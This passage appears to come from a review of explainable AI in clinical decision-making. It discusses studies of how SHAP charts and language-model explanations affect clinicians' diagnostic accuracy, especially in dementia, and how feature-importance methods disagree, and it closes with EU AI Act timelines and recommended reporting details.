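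Expertise may offer some protection. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin conditions. Among the public, a language model's explanations increased the benefit of correct predictions from 8.6 points to 13.4 and the harm of incorrect ones from 14.6 to 21.1.

Incorrect predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy. The researchers attribute this to medical training, but the task was also much harder. Without help, the doctors' first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The doctors improved most when they saw the prediction with no explanation, although the difference was not significant.

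When doctors saw the model's prediction and written explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the model was right rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

Some explanations improve decisions. Spitzer (2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists did 7.2% better with a language model's step-by-step reasoning than with its diagnosis alone. The reasoning also helped more than a list of alternative diagnoses. A SHAP chart differs from both because it shows each feature's contribution without giving an argument that a doctor can check.

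Clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse on several measures with the most detailed AI explanations than with the least detailed, according to *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024). A review of imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations.

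The table shows how much explanations changed the results compared with the model's prediction alone.

| Study | Participants | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Hospital clinicians | +1.5 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Hospital clinicians | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Khanna and colleagues, correct advice | Medical students | +4.3 points |
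| Khanna and colleagues, wrong advice | Medical students | −4.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues, written explanations | Primary care doctors | −8.1 points, not significant |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Mostly sonographers | Error 1.4 days lower, not significant |
| Spitzer, step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists | +7.2% |

The results vary too much to support a general claim that explanations help or harm clinicians' decisions. They show that greater confidence or stated trust is not evidence of better decisions.

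### Studies with dementia clinicians

In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024) surveyed 11 experts in Alzheimer's disease. Each expert diagnosed five ADNI participants from a table of features, then saw a neural network's diagnosis and a chart of each feature's contribution. The contributions came from a method similar to SHAP, and its values correlated with SHAP values at 0.92 to 0.94.

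In 71% of their answers, the experts accepted both the network's diagnosis and the reasons for it. In another 14%, they accepted the diagnosis but not the reasons. One expert objected to gender as a reason for diagnosing MCI. The network was right in all five cases, so the survey couldn't show whether a plausible chart would have led the experts to accept a wrong diagnosis. The experts themselves made 12 wrong diagnoses, and eight of those times they also rejected the network's correct one.

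The experts rated their understanding of the system at a median of 8 out of 10, but their trust in it at only 5. When they tried to predict the network's diagnosis for five new cases, 35 of their 55 predictions were correct. Self-rated understanding is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict a model's output.

*A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports a "100% trust score" from a survey of five doctors, but that score counts four who gave only conditional trust and wanted further clarification.

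Two studies from 2026 measured clinicians' decisions. In one, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebra*, asked six clinicians to judge whether patients would receive a dementia diagnosis within three years. Each clinician reviewed 20 cases with an AI dashboard and 20 without it. Accuracy was 65.8% without the dashboard and 83.3% with it. Most of the gain was among patients who would develop dementia, for whom accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.8%. For the others, it rose from 73.5% to 78.7%.

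The dashboard showed a predicted risk, risk factors, supporting evidence and suggested actions together. The experiment had no group that saw only the predicted risk, so it can't show whether the explanations contributed anything. *AD-CARE* (2026) has the same limitation, though its two neurologists and three radiologists diagnosed 100 cases faster and more accurately with an AI agent than without it.

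A better test would randomly assign dementia specialists to see no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a SHAP chart. It would include a known number of wrong predictions, so that researchers could tell whether specialists were using good judgment or just following the model.

### Showing clinicians two explanations that conflict

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how clinicians respond when explanation methods disagree. The researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a model that warns when a patient may deteriorate. For two patients, the clinicians saw the top three factors according to each of two explanation methods.

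For one patient, the vital sign that had set off the alarm came first in one list and was missing from the other. For the other patient, both lists included that vital sign, but at different ranks. The clinicians were not very concerned about these differences as long as the alerts were accurate.

The interviews are weak evidence that disagreement is harmless. Every alert in them was correct, which a clinician at the bedside wouldn't know in advance, and the researchers recorded opinions, not decisions. No published experiment seems to measure how conflicting explanations affect clinicians' decisions, and Rahman and colleagues say that little is known about the subject.

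Clinicians might prefer whichever explanation matches their expectations, as some data scientists did in Krishna and colleagues' study. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts partly because the top features were the ones they would have guessed, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

The format of an explanation can affect people's understanding and trust more than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which measures how the output changes when one feature is removed. Medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. Most of that difference came from a preference for text over charts, and disappeared when both methods used the same format.

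Short lists can also exaggerate a disagreement between the two methods. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025), two neurologists asked for no more than three to five key facts. If a display shows only the top three features and the methods swap third and fourth place, each list will include a feature that the other omits, even if the two features are almost equally important. Showing near-ties as ties would avoid this.

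### When recall and brain volume swap places

In Bloch and Friedrich's random forest and XGBoost models, SHAP ranked the medial temporal volumes first and the recall tests third, while permutation importance ranked the recall tests first. Choosing one ranking over the other doesn't change any patient's predicted risk, so any effect of that choice depends on how people use the ranking.

The SHAP ranking might lead a doctor to order a brain scan, and the permutation ranking might suggest a recall test, but the doctor needs to know which result could change this patient's care. In this invented example, the patient's risk of progression is 45% on the information available, and the model predicts the following:

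| Test | Result | Chance of that result | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story recall | Poor | 50% | 65% |
| Story recall | Good | 50% | 25% |
| Brain scan | Small medial temporal volume | 20% | 77% |
| Brain scan | Normal volume | 80% | 37% |

If the doctor would refer the patient to a specialist at a risk of 50% or more, the recall test has a 50% chance of changing the decision and the scan has a 20% chance. If the doctor would offer a treatment only at a risk of 70% or more, the recall test can't change that decision, but the scan still has a 20% chance of changing it. Which test is more useful depends on the threshold, which neither ranking takes into account, and on which tests the patient has already had.

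A developer who wants to drop costly features might remove the medial temporal volumes and keep the recall test scores after using permutation importance, but do the reverse after using SHAP. Neither choice is safe without retraining the model. The developer should also group features by what they cost to collect.

| Features removed | AUC | What the clinic saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | Nothing |
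| Medial temporal volumes | 0.81 | Nothing, because the other volumes still need a scan |
| All MRI volumes | 0.79 | The scan |
| Recall tests | 0.78 | A few minutes |

The developer has to decide whether an AUC of 0.82 instead of 0.79 is worth the price of a scan for every patient. The swapped ranks might affect which features the developer tries removing first, but they shouldn't affect the final decision.

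For a researcher naming biomarkers, swapping one method for the other could change a paper's main finding from shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe to loss of memory. Story recall doesn't belong on a list of biomarkers, because it measures a symptom and ADNI also used it to assign diagnoses. The researcher should train a model on biological features alone and rank those. Deleting recall from the chart isn't enough, because the importance of the brain volumes was calculated in a model that also had the recall scores. The two methods could still disagree about the hippocampus and the amygdala in the new model, which would matter for the paper's conclusion.

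### What regulators and reporting standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Khanna and colleagues say the Act requires explanations, which goes further than the wording Nicolson and colleagues quote.

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU adopted the final text of the amending law on 29 June 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical devices remain subject to the Act alongside the EU's device regulations, except for a narrow category that manufacturers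 can certify themselves, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A company selling an Alzheimer's classifier as a medical device would therefore normally have until August 2028 to comply.

Khanna and colleagues note that the FDA requires clear documentation for AI-based medical devices in the United States. Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, describe how they built and tested their model. Neither requires a particular explanation method or a check that two methods agree, so a company or research team could follow both and still publish a feature ranking that readers cannot interpret.

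Nicolson and colleagues suggest that regulators should also assess how explanations affect different users. Their results support this, because requiring explanations would have helped some of their clinicians and made others less accurate.

### What a paper should report

With seven details, a reader could work out why SHAP and permutation importance disagree. The examples are for a hypothetical model that predicts progression from mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

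| Detail | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale | SHAP | Probability of progression, not log-odds |
| Background data | SHAP | 200 training participants with MCI, interventional version |
| Metric | Permutation importance | Increase in log loss |
| Data split | Both | The same 180 held-out participants for both methods |
| Repeats | Both, if they use random sampling | 50 shuffles per group; 2,000 coalitions per person |
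| Feature grouping | Both | Recall tests together and medial temporal volumes together, chosen before the analysis |
| Spread over reruns | Both | Range of each group's rank over 25 retrained models |

Researchers should also publish the importance values for every feature, not just a chart of the top ten. Readers could then see which ranks are nearly tied and calculate the agreement for any set of features.

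Suppose a paper with these details ranks recall first by permutation importance and third by SHAP, as in Bloch and Friedrich's models. If those ranks hold in nearly all 25 retrained models, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers used log loss and shuffled the medial temporal volumes together, so the difference can't come from scoring only the final diagnosis or from overlap within that group. A reader could then narrow the likely causes to overfitting and overlap with the other temporal volumes.
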